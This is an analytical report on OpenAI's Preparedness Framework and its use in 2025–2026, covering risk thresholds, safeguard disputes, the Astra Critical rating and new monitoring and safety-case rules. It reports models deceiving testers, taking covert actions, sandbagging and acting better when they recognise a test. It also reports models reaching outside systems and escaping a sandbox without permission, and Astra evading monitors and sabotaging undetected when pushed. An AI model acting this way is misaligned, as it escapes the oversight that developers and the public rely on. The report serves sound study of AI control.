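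Coggins and colleagues also criticized a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if it publicly acknowledges the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Stein-Perlman thought the clause was good as written but didn't trust OpenAI to follow it. The clause makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If terrorists can already get the same help from a competitor's model, refusing them may achieve little. But a competitor's badly supervised agent doesn't make OpenAI's own agent safer, and the clause covers all the safeguards in a capability area, including those against misaligned models.

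### Requirements outside the framework

In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever a model with at least the general ability of its GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or in an evaluation. The requirement applies even to models without a High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

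In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a separate and voluntary set of rules for investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior from the previous six months. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model used tools. A model also had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI said it relied mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it was less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gained wider access.

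Under these rules, OpenAI would monitor the imagined biology model whenever an employee gave it a task that involved tools, whatever its cybersecurity rating.

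## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

The first model OpenAI treated as High matched the imagined biology model. It was an agent that could work alone on a computer, and it was High only in biology. Within fourteen months, OpenAI's models had reached High and then Critical in cybersecurity. Each time, OpenAI added substantial protection against malicious users. It was slower to add protections against the models' own actions, and it tightened those protections most after an incident that the 2025 framework hadn't clearly covered.

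### ChatGPT agent and the first High rating

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The system browses the web, runs code and fills in forms on its own virtual computer. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High in the Biological and Chemical category and applied the corresponding safeguards.

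OpenAI had been preparing for this since June, when it described plans to strengthen its safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitored conversations in two stages. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the flagged content was dangerous. OpenAI could suspend users who repeatedly asked for dangerous content.

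This is what the 2025 framework requires for a High rating in biology, where the guidelines cover theft and misuse but not a misaligned model. ChatGPT agent still had some protection against its own errors. It had to ask permission before consequential steps such as a purchase, and the user had to watch it work on some sensitive websites. OpenAI treated these protections as ordinary product safety, unrelated to the High rating.

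Later models kept the biology rating. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, with the biology safeguards it had built for GPT-5. It found the model very capable in cybersecurity but still below the High threshold, and expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". A model crossed it less than three months later.

### Sandbagging, deception and the anti-scheming study

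All these ratings assume that a model tries its best when OpenAI tests it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports on sandbagging, one of OpenAI's new Research Categories, using tests by Apollo Research. Apollo found that GPT-5's reasoning model acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. Apollo also found that the model sometimes recognized a test and considered this when deciding whether to deceive.

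OpenAI also checked the reasoning behind answers to real users for deception, and flagged 2.1% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's answers and 4.8% of o3's. Using real conversations makes it harder for a model to skew the figures by behaving better during tests. But the method finds only deception that appears in the model's written reasoning.

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), a study of whether training could reduce scheming. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate. The researchers measured covert actions, which are easier to observe. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for example by lying about what it has done or by failing a test on purpose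 to avoid the consequences of a high score.

The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini with a method called deliberative alignment. They gave the models written principles against covert action and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

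Training reduced the rate of covert actions roughly thirtyfold, to 0.4%, and the reduction carried over to situations the models hadn't trained on. A few serious failures remained, and the trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers edited the reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the edited reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it treated the situation as real. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the evaluation, so the rate among users might be higher than 0.4% by an unknown amount.

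The study provides the kind of evidence OpenAI would need to claim value alignment under the 2025 framework, but also a good reason not to accept that evidence on its own.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached High and was treating it as High because it couldn't rule this out.

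OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes several safeguards against misuse. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI also reserved advanced capabilities for users in a trusted access program.

The High guidelines for cybersecurity also require safeguards against misalignment when a model is deployed internally at large scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the launch. The framework is voluntary, but Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, which prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

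OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card.

The framework's wording fits the stricter reading better, and OpenAI issued its clarification when it released the model that the clarification exempted from the safeguards. OpenAI also assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because the model hadn't demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it might have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

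The stricter reading need not have cost OpenAI much, since a report with good test results on autonomy could have satisfied it.

### Had OpenAI already passed Critical in July 2026?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without permission during a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Several safety experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have passed the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*).

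If the unreleased model was Critical, OpenAI's rules required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the model looked "awfully like" a Critical one and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading of the framework the models met the Critical threshold, because they had operated independently and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he also saw how OpenAI could disagree, because the threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and it wasn't clear that the flaws included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

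A single incident can hardly establish that a model can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. The experts' claim is more plausible under the other Critical criterion, which is a new kind of attack on a well-defended target by a model given only a general goal. The July models had even less direction, since nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Whether their strategy was new and the target well defended is a matter of judgment.

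OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and said a review was under way. It had promised to take the review's results to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August it said it had rated Sol High rather than Critical. In September it said Astra, which was not involved in the incident, was the first model it was designating Critical. This implies that the unreleased July model had not received that rating, and OpenAI gave no reason in either announcement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had said in July that if the incident didn't count as Critical, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked.

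The incident also revived the February dispute. According to Nolan, the models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet the condition OpenAI had relied on for GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

The model that escaped lacked at least one important safeguard, monitoring. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI explained in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left out some other uses of models with tools.

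That choice may not have violated the 2025 framework, which requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", because a test isn't obviously a deployment. OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, and the July models had reduced refusals for cybersecurity requests. A developer following these rules would remove one layer of protection for the test without any clear instruction to add another. The security controls for High models apply during development, but OpenAI designed them mainly to prevent theft.

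OpenAI later said its retrospective tests showed that the safeguards then on its released products would have prevented the incident. The company had an interest in that result. If the finding is correct, OpenAI had suitable safeguards but wasn't using them where its models were most dangerous.

### The Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI's evaluators got their first strong results for Astra in early August. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and announced this the next day. After more testing, it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

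Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system. Opening a web page was enough for Astra's browser attack to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

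This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for its first High ratings, both of which were precautions. But it covers only a few systems, while the threshold requires "many", so the company still had to use judgment, and it chose to be cautious.

### How OpenAI squared the release with the rule to halt

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after confirming the rating. It had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical but had not published the update, so the rule to halt development was still in force.

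Development of Astra slowed but did not stop. On 7 August OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, tighter limits on the model's access to networks and tools, better protection of its weights, and monitoring of everything it did as an agent. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 18 August many of the paused projects were still on hold, including OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, while smaller runs went ahead. The company restarted the large run on 28 August.

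OpenAI did not discuss the halt rule when it announced the rating. It relied on the framework's more general test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and concluded that Astra's did. The framework allows this approach for a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient during development as well as at release. It remains unclear what OpenAI should have done before it knew the safeguards were sufficient.

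On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had written down a Critical standard. On a looser reading, the controls of 7 August were the standard, and OpenAI complied by pausing whatever fell short of them. The looser reading is reasonable, because a complete halt would also have stopped the work needed to find out whether the model's safeguards held. But it leaves outsiders with very little to check. OpenAI described its safeguards in some detail but set no general standard that another Critical model would have to meet.

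OpenAI could also argue that the rule didn't apply until it confirmed the rating on 1 September. That would be hard to reconcile with its earlier decisions to apply the full High safeguards to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence that either had reached the threshold. The framework also requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

### Was misalignment dealt with this time?

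OpenAI paid far more attention to misalignment in Astra than in GPT-5.3-Codex. It monitored Astra's reasoning and actions, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. It then extended the monitoring to outside customers whenever Astra used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these protections could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

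Astra did well in the tests. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and added honeypots, decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned problem. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer's decision to block an action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol.

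According to the same overview, Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

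The two findings can't be fully separated, though the distinction between capability and propensity is fair. OpenAI's evidence about Astra's propensities comes from tests, and the anti-scheming study had shown that models behave better when they think they are being tested. A model that recognized a honeypot would leave it alone. OpenAI responded by relying on alignment as the main protection, keeping monitoring as a second layer, and looking for ways to audit models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

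To limit misuse, OpenAI relied partly on choosing its users. It gave Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and trained the public version to refuse more. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. On 5 November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers for authorized security work. According to CNA, OpenAI claimed the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Refusals can't be the main protection for a model meant to attack systems, so preventing misuse depends heavily on how well OpenAI has vetted its customers.

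### The announced rewrite

On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and the confirmed rating, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It planned to combine safeguards for training and deployment, take more account of the environments in which models work, and involve outside organizations in the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of the company's main safety document, most of which it dated to 2023. However, the requirements that caused trouble in 2026, on internal deployment and on halting development, were in the April 2025 version, so the document's age doesn't fully explain the need for a revision.

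OpenAI changed its practice before it changed the framework's text. Under the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. An agent that can find unknown flaws by itself could do a lot in an hour, so OpenAI still needed the sandbox to contain it.

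On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network configuration to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026). The company later built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop.

### The safety-case guidelines

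A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries rely on safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power.

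The guidelines cover alignment, containment, monitoring and incident handling. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the details. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. They should have strong models attack their sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They should also track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and stop the work if that rate passes a set limit. This measure addresses the problem in the anti-scheming study. Another rule keeps automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there.

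Under the guidelines, several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should also review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. That would give them more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations under the 2025 framework, though the managers would still work for the chief executive. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers in charge of a run should also be held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews.

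The guidelines are narrower than the framework in one respect, because they apply only to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment. A safety case of this kind could have addressed the incident of 20 September, which happened in training. The July incident happened in an evaluation, so addressing it would depend on OpenAI's other new rules.

OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. In November it said it had already introduced safety cases and now trained frontier models without live internet access. It was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and OpenAI still used the 2025 labels when it rated GPT-6 Cyber.

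By 1 December Altman and Brockman had proposed thresholds for the whole industry, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a threshold. The thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. The requirements at the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor the model. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the thresholds.
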